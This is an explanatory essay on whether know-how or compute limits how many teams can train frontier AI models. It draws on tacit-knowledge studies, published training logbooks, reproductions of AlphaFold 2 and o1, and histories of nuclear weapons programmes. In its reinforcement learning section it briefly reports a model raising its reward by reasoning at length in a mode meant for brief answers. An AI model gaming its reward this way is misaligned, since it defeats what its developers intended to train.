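# Does know-how or compute limit how many teams can train frontier AI models?

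## What it means for know-how to limit the number of frontier teams

A frontier AI model is one close to the best available at the time. Few organisations train such models. Doing so requires data, compute (computing power, measured in operations, chips or money), and staff who can turn both into a strong model. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists talent, data and computing power among the scarce resources that keep newcomers out of the market. Investors and researchers disagree about which of these keeps out the most.

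Whether know-how limits the number of frontier teams matters for any attempt to restrict open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the parameters once they are published. Suppose the leading developers agreed not to publish the parameters of models above some level of danger. The agreement would fail if one capable developer stayed out, and a holdout is likelier among fifty capable developers than among five. The same problem applies to a rule that needs developers' cooperation. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the two companies compete fiercely for customers but both warn policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, answer that the resulting rules could entrench the largest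 companies.

Whether a team counts as "capable" also depends on how far behind the leaders it can be. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, put the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at four months since January 2026. The makers of those open-weight models count as frontier-capable if a team only has to get within half a year of the leaders, but not if it has to match them on the day.

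Know-how is everything a team must know to turn compute and data into a strong model, whether it is written in a textbook, kept in a company's private files, or found only in the habits of its engineers. How fast the number of capable teams can grow depends a good deal on where the important part of that know-how is found.

### Explicit, secret and tacit knowledge

Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, an article on how states staff their nuclear programmes, takes her definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, so that they can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is whatever nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. Secret knowledge differs from both because someone could write it down, or already has, but keeps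 it from outsiders. A training recipe in a company's internal files is explicit for the staff who read it and secret for everybody else.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, remarked that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle or swim, but could not tell how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. Polanyi (1966), in *The Tacit Dimension*, generalized this to "we can know more than we can tell". This is a stronger claim than saying that experts are too busy to write down what they know, or write it down badly. A cyclist who sincerely tries to write everything down will still leave most of it out, and a reader who memorizes the text will still be unable to ride.

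*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is a classic piece of evidence on whether this matters in a technical field, where people publish equations and diagrams. The sociologist Harry Collins traced how the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser spread to Britain from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it. The Canadians had a version running in early 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of classification. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. The case is useful because it is easy to tell whether a laser works, and because money was hardly a constraint. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

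Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried and a considerable literature existed. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved people moving for a longer stay. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

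Some of what the papers left out was unknown even to the people who wrote them. One source laboratory sent out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. But another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well.

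The study doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of tacit skill, because some of the scientists were also withholding information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article should prove you have done the work without enabling anyone else to do it, and another scientist said that he always told visitors the truth but not the whole truth. Both secrecy and tacit skill therefore contributed to the failures, and nobody can now determine how much each mattered. Collins also acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and that he had picked a new, experimental field which suited his thesis unusually well. A dozen laboratories and one device are enough to establish that a published literature can be insufficient. But they provide little evidence of how large the tacit share is in machine learning, where a stranger can copy a program exactly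 and run it, which no one could do with a laser.

In a later paper on a different experiment, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, pulled the mixture apart. A visit to a laboratory, he argued, can pass on at least five things:

- tricks that the host has concealed, or that a journal had no room for
- details that the host doesn't think to mention and the guest doesn't think to ask about
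- things one has to point at or feel
- habits that neither of them notices
- abilities like speaking one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how

He found concealment the least philosophically interesting of these, but it is very important for counting frontier teams because it works so differently from the rest.

A secret can leak in a document, and one copied file can give it to any number of organisations almost overnight and at almost no cost. Skills spread more slowly because an organisation has to learn them or hire people who have them, which takes months and depends on how many such people there are and whether they are willing to move. Carrigan gives an example of each. Soviet spies stole American blueprints during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union used them in its early nuclear experiments. Decades later, Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty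 of information for building centrifuges, but a significant number of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually worked out that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that a trace of sweat is enough to wreck a rotor at 60,000 revolutions a minute. The remedy, fabric gloves, is easy to explain once known, but the engineers lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks finding it.

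The gloves show that people can get know-how through trial and error, as well as through theft or hiring. In AI, trial and error mostly takes compute.

The routes also depend on each other. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, treats tacit knowledge as something individuals carry and others acquire by working alongside them, and adds that people usually need some of it even to interpret written instructions. A leaked recipe would then be most useful to a team that was already fairly good. Hiring one person doesn't always bring the skill along either. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* cites research by Boris Groysberg and colleagues in which top analysts' performance changed little when they switched employers together with their teammates, which suggests that some of the skill depended on the group.

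The knowledge that something can be done is a kind of know-how that is almost impossible to keep secret. The experiment in Collins's later paper measured how slowly a sapphire crystal stops ringing after someone sets it vibrating. A Moscow group had reported extraordinarily slow decay for about twenty years before anyone in the West matched its results, in 1999. The Glasgow physicists who did so kept going through months of failure because a week in Moscow and a week with a Moscow colleague had convinced them that the Russian results were real. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes similar "four minute mile" effects among AI developers. OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering), showed that such a model was possible, and several other laboratories had their own within months.

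Tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit forever. Scientists come to understand what they were doing and write it down, or a firm builds the whole procedure into a product. Two or three companies were already selling TEA lasers when Collins published. Language models may speed this up. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) claims that such models can extract tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and help pass it on to novices. If that works for the engineers who train frontier models, some of the knowledge that rivals must now hire people to get would be written down and could leak.

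### A test for the binding limit

A team needs both know-how and compute to train a frontier model, so in a loose sense both always limit the number of teams. It is more useful to ask which is the binding limit, meaning the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would add the most teams capable of training frontier models.

Suppose 40 organisations have enough compute to train a frontier model, 15 have the know-how, and 10 have both, so 10 teams are capable. If every organisation had enough compute, all those with the know-how would be capable, and the number of capable teams would rise from 10 to 15. If every organisation had the know-how instead, the number would rise from 10 to 40. Know-how is therefore the binding limit in this example, by a wide margin.

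Let $C$ be the number of organisations with enough compute, $K$ the number with the know-how and $B$ the number with both. Giving every organisation enough compute would add $K - B$ teams, and giving every organisation the know-how would add $C - B$. Since $B$ is subtracted in both cases, the binding limit is whichever input fewer organisations have. The number of capable teams alone therefore does not determine which input is scarcer. That depends on how many organisations have one input without the other, which in the example is thirty with only the compute and five with only the know-how.

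The binding limit can also change from know-how to compute while every organisation's know-how stays the same. If the next generation of models in the invented example needs ten times the compute, only eight organisations can afford it. Fifteen still have the know-how, but only six have both. Giving everyone compute would now raise the count from 6 to 15, while giving everyone know-how would raise it only from 6 to 8, so compute has become the binding limit.

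Real cases are messier, mainly because "enough" compute is not a fixed amount. Teams differ in compute efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of training compute, so a team that knows more can get by with less. The total amount of existing compute is also a poor guide to $C$. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that a lot of AI compute lies outside the top laboratories, but chips that are scattered among many owners, or already used for other work, don't give any one organisation enough for a frontier run. The test also ignores price, so it can identify know-how as the binding limit even where buying more chips would be the cheaper way to add a team.

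### Talent, compute, or both at once

Some investors and laboratory leaders say that people are the scarce input. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 essay from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, called talent "the new bottleneck in AI", arguing that compute had become more abundant. A year earlier, the essay recounts, the cost of large training runs seemed to have narrowed the field to five contenders: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Then SSI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek arrived, all claiming talent rather than scale as their main advantage. The essay also cites pay packages for star researchers in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

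Neither piece of evidence is very strong. A laboratory with less compute than its rivals has good reason to say that talent matters most. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* argues that large pay gaps would appear even if star researchers were only slightly better than an average postdoc. The premise is also out of date, since by June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the supply of computing capacity. Better evidence that talent is the limit would be an organisation with ample compute that tries to train frontier models, falls behind, and recovers after hiring experienced people without adding compute. So would a small team of veterans that gets within a few months of the leaders with a fraction of their compute.

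The opposite view, that compute dominates, is supported mainly by quantitative work. Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't close the whole gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. It called compute "the biggest factor" in who can compete at the frontier, but acknowledged that the evidence was limited. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech group, attributes 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, but finds that proprietary technique matters a good deal more below it. So the answer may depend on how close to the leaders a team must be to count as "capable".

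These findings do not directly answer how many teams there could be, because a statistical study of models can only include models that somebody managed to train. It leaves out any organisation that bought the chips and never got a decent model out of them, which is the kind of organisation the forty-organisation test needs to count. Compute could explain nearly all the difference between the models of fifteen competent developers even if know-how explained why there were only fifteen. A newcomer without famous staff that bought a large cluster and got near the frontier soon afterwards would support the compute position more directly, as would a team full of famous staff that stayed behind because it lacked chips.

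A third position is that know-how and compute may not be separate inputs. Much of the evidence for it comes from Epoch AI's essay, although the essay itself favours compute as the limit. Most of the compute that AI laboratories pay for goes to experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that could copy what others have published, use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. Teams gain know-how by running experiments, so compute produces know-how. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes further and argues that the laboratories are short of compute for experiments rather than short of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. That is one person's guess about the speed of a single laboratory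 that already had the know-how, so it doesn't show what a newcomer would lack.

The laboratories with the most compute often poach researchers from the others. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

If this is right, the condition "with the others held fixed" in the definition of a binding limit seldom holds for long, because an organisation that gets compute also gains know-how over time. A forecast therefore depends on how long that learning takes. If the thirty organisations in the invented example could each teach themselves to train a frontier model in a year, know-how would bind this year but hardly at all over five years. If it took them a decade, during which the leaders also advanced, know-how would bind over any period a forecast is likely to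 cover.

This position is the hardest of the three to test. It predicts that the same teams will have both compute and know-how, but that would also happen if money simply bought both. The useful cases are those in which an outside event separates the two, such as an export control that cuts a skilled team off from chips, or a windfall that gives an inexperienced company a very large cluster. If the skilled team then loses its people and its edge, and the inexperienced company attracts researchers and learns from its own experiments, that would support this position. If a skilled team keeps pace for years without the chips, that would instead be evidence that talent is the limit.

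## What training reports and logbooks show about the know-how

Some developers have published detailed accounts of their training runs. These accounts show what a team has to know at each step and the consequences of its mistakes, which helps establish how much of the know-how a newcomer could learn by reading.

Two of these documents give unusually frank accounts of training. In late 2021 Meta trained OPT-175B, a model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3, and later released the logbook its engineers kept during the run. The logbook is 114 pages long, according to *OPT-175B*, an engineer's online notes on the project. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts and trains open models, built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Training it on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took about a month on 384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI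 computation. SmolLM3 was not close to the frontier, and DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 has more than 500 times as many parameters, so the playbook probably understates how hard a frontier run is.

### Data and small experiments

A team first has to decide which texts to train on, and in what proportions. Intuition isn't much help with this, and published advice isn't always reliable. Hugging Face warns that scientific papers can make small models worse because their style is so narrow, even though they look like ideal training material. Hugging Face also followed a recommendation to make code a quarter of the mixture, but scores on English-language tests fell significantly, and it settled on 10%. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta's team left out parts of a public text collection, partly because those texts had made a much smaller model less stable during training.

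Developers settle such questions with ablations, small training runs that differ in a single respect. Hugging Face ran more than 100 for SmolLM3. Ablations and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. For much larger models, experimenting at full size would take too much compute. The Chinese developer Moonshot ran some of the ablations for its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on a model with 3 billion parameters.

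The hard part is knowing which results from small models will hold at full size. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a team can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, but should be much more careful about one that helps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta turned part of this judgement into a formula for Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024. Meta measured how test performance improved with compute in runs of up to $10^{22}$ operations, added results from its older models, and extrapolated over four orders of magnitude. Its forecast for a test of school science questions was only slightly too low. A newcomer can copy the method, but still has to pay for the small runs.

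Newcomers can also start from existing designs and settings. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's design, and Meta's OPT team largely copied the settings OpenAI had published for GPT-3. As Hugging Face points out, a team that starts from a proven design benefits from the results of thousands of experiments that others paid for.

### Hardware failures and unstable training

A large training run is a single computation spread over all the chips, so one broken GPU can stop the whole run. The team then has to find the faulty machine, replace it, and restart from the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the half-trained model. Over two months with 992 GPUs, Meta's OPT team restarted its run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimated another 70 or more automatic restarts. According to the notes in *OPT-175B*, the run made progress only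 52–59% of the time. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook, puts the cost of idle machines at $2,500 an hour.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, about sixteen times as many as it used for OPT. In one 54-day period it counted 466 interruptions, and 419 of them, nearly eight a day, were unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times because software handled the rest, and the run made progress more than 90% of the time. Idling that many GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour at the OPT logbook's price per chip, so automating the recovery was well worth it.

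Between the two runs, Meta automated skilled work that its engineers had done by hand. Some of the software was public, such as a tool that records what the chips were doing when a job stalled, but Meta had built other parts for its own data centres. Other developers can get something similar from their suppliers. *HLAT* (2024), on a model trained with Amazon's Trainium chips, reports uptime of 77.83% in a test run without automatic recovery and 98.81% in the main run, which used a recovery feature of the training library.

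Hardware also fails in smaller runs, but less often. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week with 480 GPUs, and says the team kept four spare machines ready. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives an average of four days between failures for the TeleChat2 models. *TrainMover* (2024) cites figures from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, so a routine that works at one size may not work at a larger one. Newcomers may also start with less reliable equipment. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that the models were trained on a brand-new cluster, which made faulty GPUs more likely.

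Training can go wrong even when every machine works. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, should fall steadily, but sometimes it jumps and doesn't come back down. When this happened to OPT-175B, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Choosing the checkpoint took judgement. The engineers had noticed that two internal signals tended to go wrong along with the loss, so they looked for a point where both were still healthy. They also tried a different training algorithm, but progress soon stalled, and they abandoned one full-scale run. The loss of Google's 2022 model PaLM spiked about twenty times, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), and Google recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data.

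Rewinding wasn't enough for DeepSeek-V4, whose largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, because the spikes kept coming back. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) traces them to extreme values in the parts of the model that send each token to a few specialized sub-networks. The developers found two fixes, one that caps the extreme values and another that chooses the sub-networks using a slightly older copy of the parameters. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand why either works. Know-how of this kind is much easier to copy than to discover. A newcomer could hardly have derived these fixes from theory, and DeepSeek discovered them while training very large models, but anyone who has read the report can copy the cap in a line or two of code.

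The mistake that wasted the most compute at Hugging Face was harder to see than a spike. SmolLM3's loss looked fine for two days, but at around 1 trillion tokens the model was scoring worse on tests than the company's previous, smaller model had at the same stage. The cause was a bug in tensor parallelism, a technique for splitting each layer of a model across several GPUs. The team had accidentally given the pieces the same random starting numbers. It restarted from the beginning, and the restart and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as much as the main run. The team found the bug within a day because it had already tested almost everything else and had kept the earlier model's scores for comparison. A team on its first run has no earlier scores of its own, although it might be able to compare against another developer's published checkpoints.

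According to the course notes, Meta's OPT team had wasted some of its early runs on a different bug in tensor parallelism. Almost four years later, although the OPT logbook was public, a team that had already done several large runs made an error in the same part of the code, so reading about a mistake evidently doesn't always prevent it.

Experience helped more with another problem on the same run. After Hugging Face replaced the program that feeds text to the model, the loss looked noisier than before. This reminded the team of a bug from a few years earlier, in which a program had failed to shuffle its text properly. The team checked the new program and found that it was reading long documents straight through, so one bad file could fill a whole batch. They fixed this by shuffling the text in advance, which took about an hour. Someone who had never seen such a curve might not have realized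 anything was wrong.

### Reinforcement learning and evaluation

Once a model can predict text well, developers improve it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Choosing the reward takes judgement, because a model can increase its score in ways that nobody wanted. SmolLM3 has one mode for brief answers and another for long reasoning. When Hugging Face rewarded the brief mode for solving maths problems, its scores rose, but the model began to reason at length in that mode too. Hugging Face adopted a penalty for overlong answers from a published paper and tried a range of limits before settling on roughly 2,500–3,000 tokens. The team had still not managed to train both modes together with reinforcement learning, because the training kept becoming unstable.

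DeepSeek changed this stage for V4. It had previously applied reinforcement learning to a mixture of tasks at once. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all, a method called distillation. Distillation can save a lot of compute. In figures from Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, reproduced by Hugging Face, a small model scored higher after 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation from a stronger model than after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

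Distillation could therefore spare a newcomer some of the hardest judgements, if someone else has published a strong enough model to learn from. It is better for catching up than for getting ahead, because the teacher model limits how good the student model can become. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation is enough on its own. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still have to build training environments and do some reinforcement learning itself.

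All of these choices depend on telling whether a model has improved, which is hard. A model can have a lower loss without being more capable, as happens when it trains on Wikipedia instead of ordinary web pages. Models also do poorly early in training on questions that ask them to pick option A, B, C or D, so Hugging Face leaves out the options at first and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. A team that didn't know this might discard a change that was working.

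Published scores can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce GPT-3's score on one reading test even when they ran the test on OpenAI's own model, apparently because the two teams had set it up differently. OpenAI could easily have written down this sort of detail. Hugging Face advises teams to reproduce other developers' results before training anything, since a faulty test would misdirect every later decision.

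### How much of the know-how is public

Developers have published designs, learning rates, methods of recovering from crashes, reinforcement learning algorithms and entire software frameworks for training. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* gives the exact proportions of each dataset. DeepSeek's report on V4 includes the number of layers, the learning rates and the limits of the cap that stopped the loss from spiking. DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best models by roughly three to six months on reasoning tests, so anyone can now read much of the design of a model about half a year behind the frontier.

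The same report devotes only two paragraphs to its more than 32 trillion tokens of pre-training data, and they list the kinds of text but not the proportions. Hugging Face considers data curation by far the most important part of training, apart from how quickly a team can try things. If that is right, DeepSeek has published the less valuable part of its recipe. The part it held back is secret rather than tacit, because DeepSeek could write down its sources and proportions.

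Detailed records of what went wrong are also scarce. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company released its full logbook so that other researchers could build on its work. Three years later, the *Salamandra Technical Report* said that developers released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions", citing Meta's as its example. For Llama 3, Meta published only a table of what caused problems during training and a few pages of explanation.

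The leading closed laboratories have become more secretive about the models themselves. In an interview, *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the AI engineering commentator Shawn Wang complained that outsiders knew less and less about what the big laboratories were doing, and that even the size of GPT-4 was still unknown. By contrast, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the makers of the OLMo models disclose enough for Hugging Face to compare their learning rates and batch sizes. Disclosure seems to have declined most at the laboratories whose know-how a newcomer would most like to have, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal.

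Someone who stole a laboratory's files would still lack some of its know-how. Schneider asked his guests what a government would still be missing if it stole GPT-4's parameters and read OpenAI's emails for a few months. Wang thought it would lack the hard-won expertise of running very large clusters, some of it specific to the data centre Microsoft built for OpenAI. Fanelli added that the thieves would already be two years behind by the time they got the model working. Neither man worked at a frontier laboratory, so these are informed guesses, but they fit what people who train models report. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that really mattered never make it into the final paper.

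A team may not need many people with this experience. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough compute could probably pre-train a model like Llama 3 today, though it hasn't shown this at anything like that size. In 2021–22 it organized the training of BLOOM, a model about as large as GPT-3, and dozens of contributors spent a year building the software and the dataset. A newcomer can now download much of what they had to build. The playbook also calls training a discipline that people learn by doing, and says that succeeding in a competitive field takes experience. Both claims can be true if the remaining skill is rare but a team needs only a handful of people who have it.

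### How fast outsiders reproduced AlphaFold 2 and o1

Another way to judge whether public information is enough is to see how quickly outsiders reproduce a breakthrough. Google DeepMind announced the results of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, well before it published the details. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team came fairly close within seven months with RoseTTAFold. The academics knew the general approach, including that AlphaFold 2 used attention (the central mechanism in language models) and that a single trained system went from related protein sequences to a finished structure. They didn't know the specific architecture, loss functions or training techniques, which DeepMind published the same day RoseTTAFold appeared.

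RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it also used around half the training compute. The gap could therefore come from details that DeepMind had held back, the smaller training run, or both.

Reasoning models spread even faster, within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed about two weeks. Measuring from o1's announcement makes the followers look somewhat closer than they were, because OpenAI had probably finished the model some time earlier. Some followers may also have used much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took around $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, compared with perhaps $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

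GPT-4 took longer to match than o1. It finished training in August 2022, and in an interview recorded before the release of Llama 3, Wang told Schneider and Hauser that no open-source model had come close to it. To match GPT-4, a laboratory first needed a very large pre-training run, whereas it could follow o1 by adding a new kind of training to a model it already had. Outsiders seem to catch up quickly when they lack only an idea, and more slowly when they also lack compute.

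News of a breakthrough can save other laboratories a lot of wasted effort, even without technical detail. When an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong or the team may have made a mistake. Once another laboratory has shown that the idea works, the team knows to keep looking for the mistake, as the Glasgow physicists did with their sapphire. The team can also more easily justify devoting compute to that approach and dropping others. It still has to work out which version of the idea succeeds and train a model with it. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run alone might take three months, during which the leaders move further ahead.

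A team can use this only if it can find its own mistakes. RoseTTAFold came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had worked on protein structure for decades. The laboratories that followed o1 already had strong language models, working clusters and people who had trained several models. If teams without these advantages tried and failed, their attempts probably went unrecorded. The few months these reproductions took therefore show how fast skilled teams can catch up, and an organization that had only bought the chips would probably need longer.

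## What the histories of nuclear and biological weapons programmes show

Governments have repeatedly tried to build nuclear and biological weapons when they had plenty of money, capable scientists and sometimes another country's documents, but few or no people who had built such weapons before. A company that has just bought a large cluster and has never trained a big model is in a similar position. Such companies rarely write about their failures, but historians and sociologists have studied weapons programmes for decades, including some that failed.

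The best-known study is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh. They questioned the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb, which assumes that the knowledge needed to build one is in documents that will survive. If some of that knowledge exists only in people, and those people retire without training successors, a later generation would have to work that part out again. They looked for evidence in the wartime history of Los Alamos (the American laboratory that designed the first bombs), in interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and in the histories of later programmes. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

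### How Los Alamos underestimated the work

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, physicists had the idea of the bomb and understood most of the nuclear physics. They expected the hard part to be producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once the material was available. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the buildings had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered around 3,000.

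Tacit knowledge explains only part of this growth. The laboratory took on the work of purifying plutonium, which it could have left to the site that produced the plutonium. In 1944 its scientists also discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied, and they had to abandon one of their designs. They had lacked a measurement, which anyone could have copied from a report once somebody had made it.

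But many of the most demanding problems were practical ones that the physicists had thought trivial. For example, they planned to buy one major component from the military but ended up designing it themselves. They also had to work in a less familiar branch of physics, where their early work was too formal and mathematical. The physicists at Los Alamos may have been the most talented group ever assembled, but most of the simple intuitions they needed for this work reportedly came from Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with immense experience in the field.

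MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that Los Alamos might have lacked only written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They doubt it, but acknowledge that historians of the laboratory had not studied the question. It matters because a newcomer can find a metallurgist in most countries but may be unable to find anyone with experience of a device that only one laboratory has built.

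### What weapons designers said about judgement

By the 1980s, American designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines that simulated a nuclear explosion. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these programs accounted for at best 95% of what happened, and sometimes only half. The designers adjusted each program until it matched the results of past tests, and they considered a new prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured explosive power. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and the designers didn't know why.

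The designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a computer program to trust and which small changes in a weapon would matter. The factories needed this judgement too. Parts often arrived with slight nicks and scratches, and throwing them all away would have cost too much, so the factories asked the designers which defects were harmless. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150–200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

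One designer had tried to write all this down in a classified textbook, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Recruits with a background in relevant physics took about five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to train fully. They learned by working next to senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals, so a designer who left would have taken only part of the laboratory's judgement with them. One interviewee thought there were about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and another thought there were about seventy.

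The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958. The interviewees recalled that some senior staff left and that those who remained, especially the younger ones, came to trust the computer programs more. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons, and they began to doubt many of the weapons in the arsenal. The United States has since stopped testing again. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the weapons scientists, describes them trying to use simulations to train a new generation to maintain devices that nobody can test.

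The designers had an interest in saying all this, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and it is a good argument against a ban that their skills fade without practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have liked to claim that their programs were enough. Managers at both laboratories have since maintained that the reliability of the arsenal ultimately depends on expert judgement, but according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the physicists Ray Kidder and Richard Garwin dispute their argument.

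The interviews are also better evidence about advanced weapons than about simple ones. Most of the designers had spent their careers making weapons smaller and lighter, which brought the designs close to the point where a slight change could make them fail. They agreed that this work required experience. A larger, cruder weapon tolerates much larger errors, so a country that wanted only that might need less judgement.

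### Why later programmes had to reinvent part of the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for each country's nuclear weapons programme, and the five best-documented later programmes all took at least as long as the first. They should have been much quicker if a diagram and a textbook were enough to build a weapon.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Had worked with an earlier successful team | Began by copying a design |
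|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet bomb programme is the closest case to a pure test of how much documents help. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, decided that copying that design was safer than using the team's own. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Fuchs's information saved some effort, because it made the team confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans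 had.

Britain also had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They compiled a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare them most of the laborious work. They knew what the finished bomb looked like, but often not how to make its parts. The first plan for Britain's atomic research centre had fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British team also changed the design as it worked, so its bomb was not an exact copy of the American one.

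Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, though it should have been faster if personal contact were the main thing a programme lacked. MacKenzie and Spinardi explain that Britain had fewer resources for producing fissile material and that other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff, while Stalin gave his programme enormous priority. These are good reasons, and they show how hard it is to infer the importance of tacit knowledge from how long a programme took. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves decline to draw any conclusion about how many months or years it takes to design a bomb.

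China had to manage without either kind of help. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb and then reneged. Chinese scientists remembered the two Soviet weapons designers sent to them as "mute monks who would read but not speak", although the designers did leave behind some useful shredded documents.

Pakistan's case bears more directly on the question, because China apparently gave it much of what the earlier programmes had to produce themselves. *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. An American official compared the design to a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee a good cake on the first try. Dennis, a historian with no access to classified material, concludes that the gift hardly sped up the programme, because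 the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the bomb.

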